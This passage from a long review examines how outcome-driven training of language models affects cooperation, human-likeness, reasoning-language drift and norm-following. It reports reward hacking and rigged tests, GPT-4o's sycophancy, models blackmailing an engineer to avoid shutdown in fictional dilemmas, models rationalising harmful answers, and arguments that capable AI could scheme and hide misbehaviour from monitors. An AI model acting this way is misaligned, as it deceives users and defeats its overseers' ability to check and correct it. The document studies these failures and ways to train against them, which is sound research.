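Rewards for correct mathematics hardly affected cooperation. Rewards for working code lowered it by about 4 points in single decisions but made no clear difference over 200 rounds. Reinforcement learning that rewards the model for following explicit constraints on its answers raised cooperation the most over 200 rounds, and only RLHF raised it more in single decisions. A final stage of training on software repair also changed little, but its reward compared each repair with a reference patch, so this stage is closer to imitation than to outcome-driven training.

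The difference between the two families might come from their other training. DeepSeekMath specialises in mathematics, which could make it more likely to treat a game as a calculation. Nemotron-Cascade learned from general conversations and human preferences before it was trained on mathematics. Two families aren't enough to test this explanation.

These studies give only weak evidence that outcome training erodes cooperation, because none of them trains two copies of one base model on the same problems, one by imitating solutions and the other by reward, and then compares how they play. Such an experiment would also need to test each copy with and without written reasoning, and with and without an instruction to maximise its points. There is much stronger evidence that asking a model to reason, or telling it to pursue its own payoff, can reduce cooperation without further training.

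## Whether post-training makes models less human-like

Cooperation games cover only a few kinds of choice, so they can't show how closely a model resembles people in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They gathered transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments into a dataset called Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions one participant read, everything they saw and every response they gave. In one experiment, people saw words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones.

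A language model reads the transcript and assigns a probability to each response the participant gave. Its score is the average of

−log(probability of the participant's response)

A lower score means the model predicts people better. The base model Qwen2.5-72B did best, scoring 1.557, which is what a model would get by giving every actual response a probability of 21%.

This score rewards a model for matching how often people do each thing. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B.

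| Model's prediction | Average score | Choices guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 0.61 | 70% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.69 | 50% |
| 99% A, 1% B | 1.39 | 70% |

The last model correctly predicts which choice is more popular, but with far too much confidence, so it scores worse than random guessing.

### A small, consistent loss

Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people's behaviour better in almost every comparison. The researchers measured the gap in each experiment using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary), and then averaged the results.

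| Type of post-trained model | Average loss compared with the base model (d) |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (trained to follow users' requests) | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Vision (trained to process images as well as text) | 0.07 |

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, so these losses are very small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random score from a reasoning model would be worse than a random score from its base model about 54% of the time. But a small difference can still be very consistent. Some people are much harder to predict than others, which increases the standard deviation and so lowers d. Post-training could therefore make every participant slightly harder to predict and still produce a d of 0.14.

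The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people, so the gap could have widened even if the newest instruction-tuned models resemble people as closely as older ones did.

One possible explanation is that post-training only makes models less random, much as a lower temperature does. In the example above, that would move a model from the first prediction to the third, which worsens the score but leaves the share of correct guesses at 70%. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that post-trained models also guessed fewer choices correctly. Post-training must therefore have changed which response the models gave the highest probability. Reduced randomness may still explain part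 of the decline, but the check doesn't show how much.

The test format doesn't explain the loss either. The main results come from plain transcripts without the chat formatting that post-trained models usually receive, but adding that formatting made their predictions worse. Telling models the participant's age, nationality, education or clinical diagnosis made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

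### Why outcome rewards can't be the whole cause

If outcome rewards were the main reason for the loss, reasoning models should have lost far more human-likeness than instruction-tuned models, but the difference was only 0.03. Developers usually train reasoning models on demonstrations too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards. The score also uses the probabilities a model assigns while reading a transcript, so reasoning models didn't reason before each response. As the cooperation games showed, reasoning can change a model's choices a great deal, so the difference may be larger in ordinary use.

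Still, the instruction-tuned models' loss shows that post-training can make a model less human-like without focusing on reasoning. Even training a model only to imitate demonstrations does nothing to preserve people's typical mistakes if the demonstrations are all good answers.

Post-training can also make a model more human-like. Researchers fine-tuned Centaur on the choices of participants in psychology experiments, and it became better at predicting people in experiments that weren't in its training data. The gain was d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.5. The effect of post-training on human-likeness therefore depends on what the model is trained to do.

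The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. People often reason with shortcuts that lead to wrong answers. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may reproduce these shortcuts and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Payoff learning should overwrite any habit that lowers reward, and few users would want a model that still made these mistakes.

### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language

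The difference between outcome training and imitation is clearer in the text a model writes before its answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained directly from a base model. Its reward depended on giving correct answers and putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags, not on what the reasoning said. The model's success rate on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

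R1-Zero's training included a KL penalty, but with a weight of only 0.001. Every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. By the earlier calculation, this penalty could hardly have kept R1-Zero's language close to that of its base model.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave related models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese to find out which stage of training causes language mixing (*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*).

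| Model | Latest type of training | Problems on which it switched language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Next-token prediction | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Demonstrations and RLHF | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B (later version) | RLVR | 29.2% |

Demonstrations and human preferences favour text in one language, which may be why the second model switched languages least. A separate model, tested at several points during RLVR, mixed languages more as training went on. Attempts that mixed languages were more often correct than other attempts at the same problem, so GRPO reinforced them.

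Mixing languages can help a model reason. When Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from using English on the Chinese problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved its accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The model therefore seems to have learned to mix languages, which often helps, and to do so even on problems where it doesn't help.

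The DeepSeek models fit this account less well. R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems. Its successor R1 did so on 27.1%, even though DeepSeek had rewarded it for keeping to one language. Li and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero switched so little because they always took the model's most likely next token, which can hide rarer behaviour. But they tested R1 the same way, so this doesn't explain why R1 switched more.

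It is also debatable whether mixing languages makes a model less human-like. Bilingual people often switch languages in conversation, sometimes because one language has a more precise word. They do this much less in writing. A model that mixes languages therefore differs from most of the text it learned from, but it resembles the way some of the people who wrote that text talk.

### How far the drift could go

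Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that outcome rewards alone set no limit on how far a model's language can drift. They measure drift as the KL divergence of the model from human language, which is large when the model gives very low probability to things people would write. A model that imitates a fixed set of texts can drift only so far, because it can't fit those texts while giving them almost no probability. But if only the answer earns reward, the reasoning can take any form that still leads to the right answer.

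A further theorem states that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. The definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so the theorem does not show that developers must choose between readable reasoning and the best performance. Suppose people get a question wrong 10% of the time. A model that gets it wrong 1% of the time has drifted by 0.14, and one that gets it wrong 0.01% of the time has drifted by 0.60, even if both explain themselves in plain English. The drift more than quadruples for a gain in accuracy of less than one percentage point, and it would be infinite for a model that never got the question wrong.

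Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come from the answers alone. They argue that on problems people can't solve, a model that kept to human reasoning would have to reach right answers through wrong arguments, so its words would no longer mean what they used to. However, a model could also find a correct argument that nobody had thought of and write it in plain English, which would be readable even though it was improbable as human text.

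The theorems show only what outcome training allows. To test what usually happens, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on school mathematics, once by imitating worked solutions and once by RLVR. Other models then received part of the reasoning, without the question, and predicted which answer it would lead to.

| Model | Correct before training | Correct after RLVR | Reasoning after RLVR, compared with imitation |
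|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | Harder to follow |
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 12% | Harder to follow |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 61% | 79% | About the same |

The figures before training count a problem as correct if either the first or the last answer the model gave was right. The readability results held when Sullivan and Koller compared models with similar accuracy. They conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour, but not when it only has to use what it already knows, as Qwen mostly did. Three models and one set of problems are weak evidence for this. Llama and Gemma still failed most of the problems, so some of their reasoning may have been hard to follow because it was muddled.

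Separately trained copies of Llama were also worse at following one another's reasoning after RLVR than after imitation, and so were copies of Gemma. Each copy had changed in a different way. In these runs, being misunderstood didn't lower the reward, and outcome-driven training preserves a shared language only when it does.

### Paying a model to keep to one language

Developers can discourage unclear reasoning by rewarding readable text. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. Guo and colleagues report that the reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but that they kept it because people prefer text they can read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer account of the same project, reports that the team also removed mixed-language reasoning from the examples for later fine-tuning.

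Other developers disagree about how much keeping a model to one language harms its performance. *Magistral* (2025) reports that early versions of a reasoning model from the French company Mistral often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Adding 0.1 to the reward when the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language almost stopped the mixing without harming performance. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), by contrast, found that enforcing one language made models significantly worse at reasoning. The effect may depend on how well a model already reasons in the language it has to use.

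A model can learn to game a crude language check, as the compliance inequality predicts. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that a model called M-Thinker filled its reasoning with Chinese and English words but included enough of the required language to satisfy an automatic detector.

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't always change the language a model reasons in. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, began with models that never reasoned in Greek, even when asked in Greek. After fine-tuning on Greek examples, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. After reinforcement learning for accuracy, the rate was still about as high, at 98.2%. This training also reduced the share of answers that didn't follow the requested format from 24% to 2.5%.

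In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, however, rewarding correct answers did change a model's language. The model initially reasoned in Chinese only some of the time. Training made it use Chinese more often, both on the prompts where it earned reward and on another kind where it never did. The difference between the two results fits the payoff equations, since reward has fewer alternatives to select from when one habit appears in 98% of attempts than when the model has a mixture of habits.

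### Resembling people without following their norms

A model that mixes languages in reasoning nobody else reads breaks no norm, just as a person doesn't when taking private notes in shorthand. But if a user has asked for an answer in a particular language, an answer that drifts into another fails to follow instructions. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could answer in the requested language, across eight languages, when they were free to reason in any language. On the hardest problems, one reasoning model did so less than 90% of the time for six of the eight languages, and another fell below 90% for seven. Models without reasoning showed no such breakdown in the main tests.

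As in the earlier example of speeding, a change in behaviour can affect human-likeness and norm-following in different ways.

| Change in behaviour | Human-likeness | Norm-following |
|---|---|---|
| A driving program stops speeding | Falls | Rises |
| A model stops making common reasoning errors | Falls | Unchanged |
| A model that never cheated starts cheating as often as people do | Rises | Falls |
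| A model picks up a harmless habit that most people have | Rises | Unchanged |

A worse score on Psych-201 could come from either of the first two changes, so it isn't evidence that a model follows fewer norms. A better score could likewise come from either of the last two.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether language models can tell a norm from a habit. A small Gemma model, as the newcomer, discussed difficult exam questions with two other agents. The two agents followed an unstated rule, such as including a lightning bolt in every message, and replied only "No response." when the newcomer broke it. Joining the discussion made the newcomer's answers more accurate, so it had a reason to learn the rule. The 48 rules were arbitrary and some used invented words, so the models were unlikely to have learned them from human text.

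Newcomers that had only a record of earlier discussions rarely followed the rule, even when the newcomer was a frontier model. The researchers then added a second model to study the transcripts and edit the newcomer's messages to fit the rule. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, the newcomer followed the rule about 69% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for two other models.

Next, the two established agents acquired habits that nobody enforced, such as using the word "side" or a star symbol. The editing models copied these habits too, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the most. One model correctly worked out that messages needed a lightning bolt, but concluded that they also needed a star, "side" and the invented word "velmish".

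Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it has no downside. One version of the editor even had instructions to match the patterns in the transcripts, which include the habits. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a downside by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer able to distinguish which behaviour mattered would have skipped the sonnet and kept the lightning bolt.

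Instead, both norm-following and accuracy fell steeply, each by more than half with Gemma 4 31B as the editor. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the habits and ran out of room for the norm and the answer. Their evidence, which is suggestive but indirect, is that the versions that had copied the most before generally lost the most.

Children also copy pointless actions, a behaviour psychologists call over-imitation. For example, a child who sees an adult tap a box before opening it may tap the box too, although it opens just as well without the tap. According to research cited by Wynn and colleagues, children often do this because they think the action is a norm. They also copy selectively. In experiments by Keupp and colleagues (2016), preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a material cost.

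Over-imitation in children can therefore be part of learning norms, while the models seem to have copied whatever they saw. The comparison is rough, because the children and the models had different tasks, and a word limit is a different kind of burden from giving up something one wants. Wynn and colleagues also didn't compare models before and after outcome training, so their results don't show that rewards caused the failure. The results do suggest that better imitation of people wouldn't be enough to teach a model which behaviour a group enforces.

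## Training methods that keep a human or normative signal

According to the theory, a norm can persist under payoff learning if learners keep copying people who follow it or if the payoff penalises breaches. Developers can use either approach while still training a language model on outcomes. They can preserve copying by rewarding the model for resembling human work, or change the payoff by adding a reward for human approval, for following written principles or for obeying one specific rule.

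### Rewarding answers that look human

Damani and colleagues designed a method called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning) to prevent the failures described earlier: the rewritten programs, the ominous stories and the rigged tests. VARL trains two models together. The generator does the task, while the discriminator learns to tell the generator's answers from a set of demonstrations. Each round of training has four steps:

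1. The generator writes several answers to a problem, and an automatic check scores each one 1 or 0.
2. The discriminator estimates the probability, D, that an answer came from the demonstrations.
3. Each answer earns its score from the check multiplied by D, and GRPO updates the generator.
4. The discriminator trains on demonstrations and on generated answers that passed the check.

A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks. A correct answer earns little if it is easy to recognise as the model's.

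Because the discriminator keeps learning, the reward for a habit depends on how much the model overuses it. An ideal discriminator would set

D = share of demonstrations with the habit / (share of demonstrations with it + share of the model's passing answers with it)

In the arithmetic puzzle, 10% of the demonstrations rigged the test. The table shows what a passing answer would then earn.

| Share of the model's passing answers that rig the test | Reward for rigging | Reward for an honest solution |
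|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 96% | 0.09 | 0.96 |

Rigging gets less reward than honesty once the model does it more often than the demonstrators. This resembles copying from a population whose habits never change, so payoff learning can't pull the whole group away from the norm. But as the first row shows, the same reward increases rigging if the model does it less often than the demonstrators. VARL therefore protects human-likeness directly, but protects a norm only as far as the demonstrators follow it.

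Damani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks.

| Task | Improvement with VARL | Outcome training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faulty programs | Correct repairs rose from 50% to 65% | Similar accuracy, but much larger edits |
| Writing stories | Wins against human stories rose from 2% to 22% | Slightly more wins, but less varied and less human-like stories |
| Arithmetic puzzle with a flawed check | Correct solutions rose from 20% to 60% | Cheating in over 96% of attempts |

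In the first task, the sizes of VARL's edits closely matched those of human programmers. In the second, a judge model still chose the human story almost four times out of five. In the puzzle, VARL solved nearly as many problems as a model trained with a check it couldn't rig. Cheating rose around the 30th training step, then fell to about 1%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once rigged tests became common, the discriminator learned to recognise them as the model's work. An ideal discriminator would have stopped discouraging them at 10%, so the formula can't fully explain the result. The model's rigged tests may have looked different from the demonstrators'.

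When the researchers added the two scores instead of multiplying them, a rigged test still got its full point for passing, and the model did worse on the puzzle. Their method also leaves out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, which may have mattered more than they discuss. If seven honest attempts fail and a rigged one scores 0.01, the division would give the rigged one an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1. A developer who kept the division could therefore lose much of the protection against rigged tests on problems the model has no honest way to solve.

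A KL penalty also holds the model near its earlier behaviour, but it did not prevent the cheating in tests by Damani and colleagues. They tried weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 after training on demonstrations. They explain that the penalty measures changes token by token, whereas cheating is a property of the whole answer. A rigged answer can reuse most of the tokens in an honest one. However, even the largest of these weights would offer almost no protection according to the formula given earlier. A heavier penalty might have worked better on the puzzle, but in the story task the penalty was already limiting the gains in quality.

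VARL has so far been tested only on a small scale, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training two models against each other can be unstable. The method also needs a fair number of demonstrations, which don't exist for problems that nobody has solved. The demonstrations for the puzzle came from another AI model, so that result isn't evidence about whether VARL makes models resemble people.

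The method also preserves only what is in the discriminator's input. When that input was whole stories, the discriminator relied heavily on their length, so the researchers used summaries of plot, style and tone instead. In the other two tasks, they gave the discriminator the model's answer without its reasoning, so the reward did nothing to keep that reasoning close to ordinary language.

Reinforcement learning can also be used mainly to make a model behave more like people. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to play users, fictional characters and school pupils. A judge model scored and criticised each attempt. The Qwen model then tried again with the criticism in its prompt, and GRPO reinforced the better attempts. The average score across ten tasks rose from 0.53 to 0.73. GRPO using the scores alone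 reached 0.68, so most of the gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning.

One of the ten tasks was to reproduce pupils' mistakes in mathematics, and the model's score on it rose from 0.46 to 0.56. Rewards for correct answers would remove such mistakes, but this training rewarded the model for reproducing them. Some of the other tasks, such as working out what a character believes, measure skill more than resemblance to humans, so the average overstates how much more human-like the model became.

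### Rewarding approval

RLHF has long rewarded models for answers that people approve of. People can disapprove of a rude or dishonest answer even when they can't demonstrate a better one, so this reward works more like social sanctions than like imitation. However, a model can also earn good ratings by flattering its raters.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty or their own interests. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened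 its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company hadn't enforced that norm strongly enough in training or testing.

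OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the case can't show how much the ratings contributed. It does show why approval is an imperfect substitute for a norm. A norm depends on what people expect of one another, but a thumbs-up records only that one user liked one answer. Many people who enjoy flattery, for example, would still object to an adviser who flatters everyone.

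If a model games human approval, a developer can find out which behaviour is earning the approval and correct it. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users rate the model well. These tests would catch a bad model after training. Changing the reward could prevent the problem earlier, but the developer first has to know which behaviour to stop rewarding.

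### Turning principles into rewards

Some developers write down the principles a model should follow in a document called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a method in which a second AI compares pairs of answers against the constitution, and its preferences supply the reward. People choose the principles, but the AI applies them, and its overall verdict doesn't show which principle led it to prefer one answer.

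Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, made the verdict easier to inspect by dividing Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 separate items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Their experiments used 89 of these items, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. To measure sycophancy, a grader compared an answer with new answers to the same question, asked without the user's opinion.

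The researchers first set the itemised reward's weights to match an AI's rankings of answers, and found that the reward favoured sycophancy. They then changed the reward to penalise sycophancy and trained models on it. The models' answers depended much less on users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of training. In a related test with gender-biased preference data, ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the itemised reward reproduced much less of it.

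This is good evidence that a developer can repair a faulty approval signal, but it doesn't show that the repair survives prolonged optimisation. Gaebler and colleagues generated a set of answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model to imitate the highest-scoring one. Training therefore couldn't find and reinforce weaknesses in the grading over thousands of rounds, as reinforcement learning can. The researchers cite other work showing that models can exploit rewards of this kind. Someone also has to decide how to weigh the principles, because increasing the reward for fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful.

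OpenAI's own figures suggest that models can follow written principles more closely even as outcome training grows. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec partly as a training target. OpenAI's alignment blog reports compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for the reasoning model o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Reasoning models generally complied more than the quicker "Instant" models released around the same time. This counts against the idea that outcome training inevitably weakens norms. But OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test, and the models differ in many ways besides the amount of outcome training.

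### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Another approach is to teach the principles before reinforcement learning begins. The aim is to give the model an equivalent of internalisation in people.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the assistant's choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Fine-tuning on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma, worked just as well.

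In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Gains from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not reward the model for losing them. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it.

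Documents that explain what a set of examples has in common can change how a model generalises from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a Llama model on the same conversations, which expressed a liking for some cheeses over others. Beforehand, one copy had trained on documents that explained these tastes by a preference for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a preference for American things. The first copy then favoured cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political positions. The newcomers in the lightning-bolt experiment lacked such an explanation and copied both habits and norms.

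In dilemmas like Anthropic's, the same approach, using both documents and demonstrations, reduced the misconduct rate from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Demonstrations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%.

### When the reward favours the breach

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether such training holds when a later reward conflicts with it. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, a constitution that forbade gaming evaluations and helping anyone cause serious harm. To do this, they trained it on documents and demonstrations and used reinforcement learning with an AI judge. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

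Training in coding environments with loopholes raised the original model's hacking rate on one set of impossible tasks from 3% to 38%. The models that had learned the constitution also learned to hack, and mixing in more constitution training didn't reduce the hacking. But they still hacked less than the original model on short writing tasks that looked nothing like the coding environments.

The second test rewarded models for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models trained on the constitution had reached 60% by then, and had roughly caught up with the original model by step 120. When the researchers also rewarded following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate at step 120 was 65%.

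Knowing the rules also changed how the models explained their breaches. The models trained on the constitution preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. Li and colleagues found that explaining the values behind rules made such reinterpretation rarer, but Khursheed and colleagues found that the reasons made little difference once the reward opposed the rules. However, their constitution gave rather odd reasons, deriving even the rule against harm from America's interests, so better reasons might stay effective for longer.

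These results are a serious problem for the hope that a model will keep its principles whatever it later earns reward for. They are weaker evidence about whether penalties for breaches work, because the second test didn't apply the constitution reward to the disguised requests, and harmful answers to those requests still earned full reward.

### Penalising the breach itself

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, penalized the forbidden act itself. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner that copied the model's previous move. If both players cooperated, each earned 3 points, and if both defected, each earned 1. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator earned nothing. The prompt used neutral labels for the two actions and asked the model to aim for the highest score.

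The rule was not to defect against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. Defecting gained the model 1 point in any round, whatever its partner did, but breaking the rule was penalised 3 points. Since the program detected every breach, the compliance inequality predicts that the model will obey.

| Reward during training | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect |
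| The penalty alone | Almost never to break the rule, and to cooperate in general |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Its own points and the penalty | To mix cooperation and defection while avoiding breaches |

The last row is the closest to outcome training with a built-in norm. The model still pursued points, but mostly where the rule allowed it. Tennant and colleagues also trained a model on the selfish reward first and switched to a moral one halfway through. The model then unlearned some of its defection, so training on a new reward can partly undo a habit learned from an earlier one.

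The models trained on the penalty also kept to the rule in four other games with different payoffs. The model rewarded for both players' points did less well, because it kept cooperating in a game where defecting would have earned the pair more. It seems to have learned to cooperate, which raised the total in training, rather than to aim for the highest total. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the moral lesson generalises. Tennant and colleagues' own results support this objection. When they swapped the meanings of the two action labels used in training, the model's behaviour changed, so its behaviour depended partly on the labels.

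The method also requires someone to define a separate reward for each environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can detect a breach by checking two moves. Detecting dishonest advice or a test that a model has quietly weakened takes judgement, so the penalty would again depend on a person or a judge model that could miss the breach.

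## Whether much more outcome training would erase inherited norms

Every language model discussed so far learned from human text before anyone rewarded it for results, and most of the experiments added only a modest amount of outcome training. Future models may get far more, which might wear away the norms they learned from human text. Those norms might instead survive as part of a character that training keeps reusing. Two essays from February 2026 support opposite answers.

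### The case that search is ruthless

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that the norms would go. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects it to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, unless somebody invents a way to prevent this. The argument runs as follows:

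1. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work.
2. Only two explanations hold up in practice. Either the AI imitates what skilled people do, or it searches for actions that will bring about a result it wants.
3. Imitation passes on human restraint, because most of the people it copies aren't ruthless.
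4. Search is ruthless by default, because it picks whatever brings about the result.
5. Going far beyond what people already know requires search.
6. An AI that goes far beyond human knowledge will therefore be ruthless by default.

Byrnes calls search "consequentialism" and uses the term for both planning ahead and reinforcement learning. Outcome training therefore adds search to a model first trained to imitate.

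The claim that search is ruthless resembles the compliance inequality. In Byrnes's example, the rule "lying is bad" turns into "getting caught lying is bad." A payoff learner who faces a fine makes the same change when he learns to hide his violations.

The conclusion doesn't depend on whether language models lead to superintelligence. If they keep relying on imitation, Byrnes expects them to fall short and another kind of AI to replace them. If developers find a way to take them much further, he expects that way to be search.

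Byrnes thinks present language models get almost all of their ability from imitation. He cites, among other work, Yue and colleagues' finding that base models can match outcome-trained ones if given enough attempts. He therefore treats the good conduct of today's models as weak evidence about how later systems will behave. His argument is hard to test now, because he expects decent behaviour until search supplies most of a model's ability.

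To explain why the decency learned from human text wouldn't last, Byrnes imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years. To do what humanity did, they would have to invent new fields and build further fields on those. They would need to keep updating their weights with their own discoveries and have some way to decide which discoveries to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, mistakes would accumulate. If they kept what worked, search would slowly replace human text as the source of their knowledge, and the decency learned from that text would gradually weaken.

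### Could human aims survive?

People plan ahead and learn from results, and they built a civilisation that way, yet most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes accepts this counterexample and attributes it to social instincts, which evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks a similar solution for AI probably exists but that nobody has found it.

A language model might not need such instincts if it learned human aims from text and then judged new experience by them. Several commenters on Byrnes's essay make versions of this reply. One points out that people interpret their experiences using values they already hold, which often strengthens those values. The same commenter suggests that developers could keep training a model's character throughout its later learning, so that good conduct never becomes a negligible share of what it learns from.

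The payoff-biased equation gives a rough idea of how much character training this would take. Suppose that in each round, outcome training lowers the share of attempts that follow a norm, p, by 0.1 × p(1 − p), while character training closes a fraction c of the remaining gap to full compliance. The change is then

Δp = c(1 − p) − 0.1 p(1 − p) = (1 − p)(c − 0.1p)

| Gap closed by character training in each round (c) | Where norm-following settles |
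|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% or more | 100% |

These levels don't fall, however long the training lasts. They depend on the relative strength of the two kinds of training, not the total amount of outcome training, so dilution isn't inevitable. But a burst of character training at the start only delays the loss, because c drops to zero when the burst ends.

The calculation also assumes that character training covers the situations where breaking a norm earns reward. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiments, it mostly didn't. A developer can't easily write examples for situations the model will encounter only after it has gone beyond human knowledge.

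Another commenter expects AIs to end up honest because pretence is hard to keep up. Someone who only pretended to care about his friends would usually be found out, and developers can watch an AI far more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes replies that lying drains people emotionally because they care, and that a capable mind needn't find it difficult. A scheming AI can notice and copy whatever an honest one does to earn trust. Training a model against a detector that reads its internal states may also teach it to hide its thoughts.

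In terms of the inequality, this dispute is about whether the chance of detection keeps up with an AI's ability to conceal misbehaviour. Nobody has evidence on that for systems much more capable than today's. Byrnes's reply shows that a scheming AI could behave as well as an honest one while watched, but it doesn't show that training would produce a scheming one. Both would get the same reward, and a model that starts out honest would have less to learn by staying honest than by becoming a schemer.

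In *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Joel Leibo and colleagues (2024) propose that each community defines appropriate conduct by what it encourages and discourages. People learn the pattern from experience, then act as someone like them would act in that situation. This account of why people behave well puts less weight on inborn drives than Byrnes does, much as Heyes puts less weight on them than Chudek and Henrich do. It implies that the danger in outcome training is the lack of a community that reacts to breaches, and that a model could keep its norms through any amount of training if such a community existed.

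That would be good news for developers, because they can train a model with disapproval more easily than they can give it instincts. However, if Byrnes is right about search, a model trained this way would learn which misbehaviour its community can detect.

### The case that training refines a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a reason to expect inherited conduct to last. A base model has to predict what all sorts of people and fictional characters would write, so it learns to simulate them. Post-training then refines one of these characters, which the researchers call the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character.

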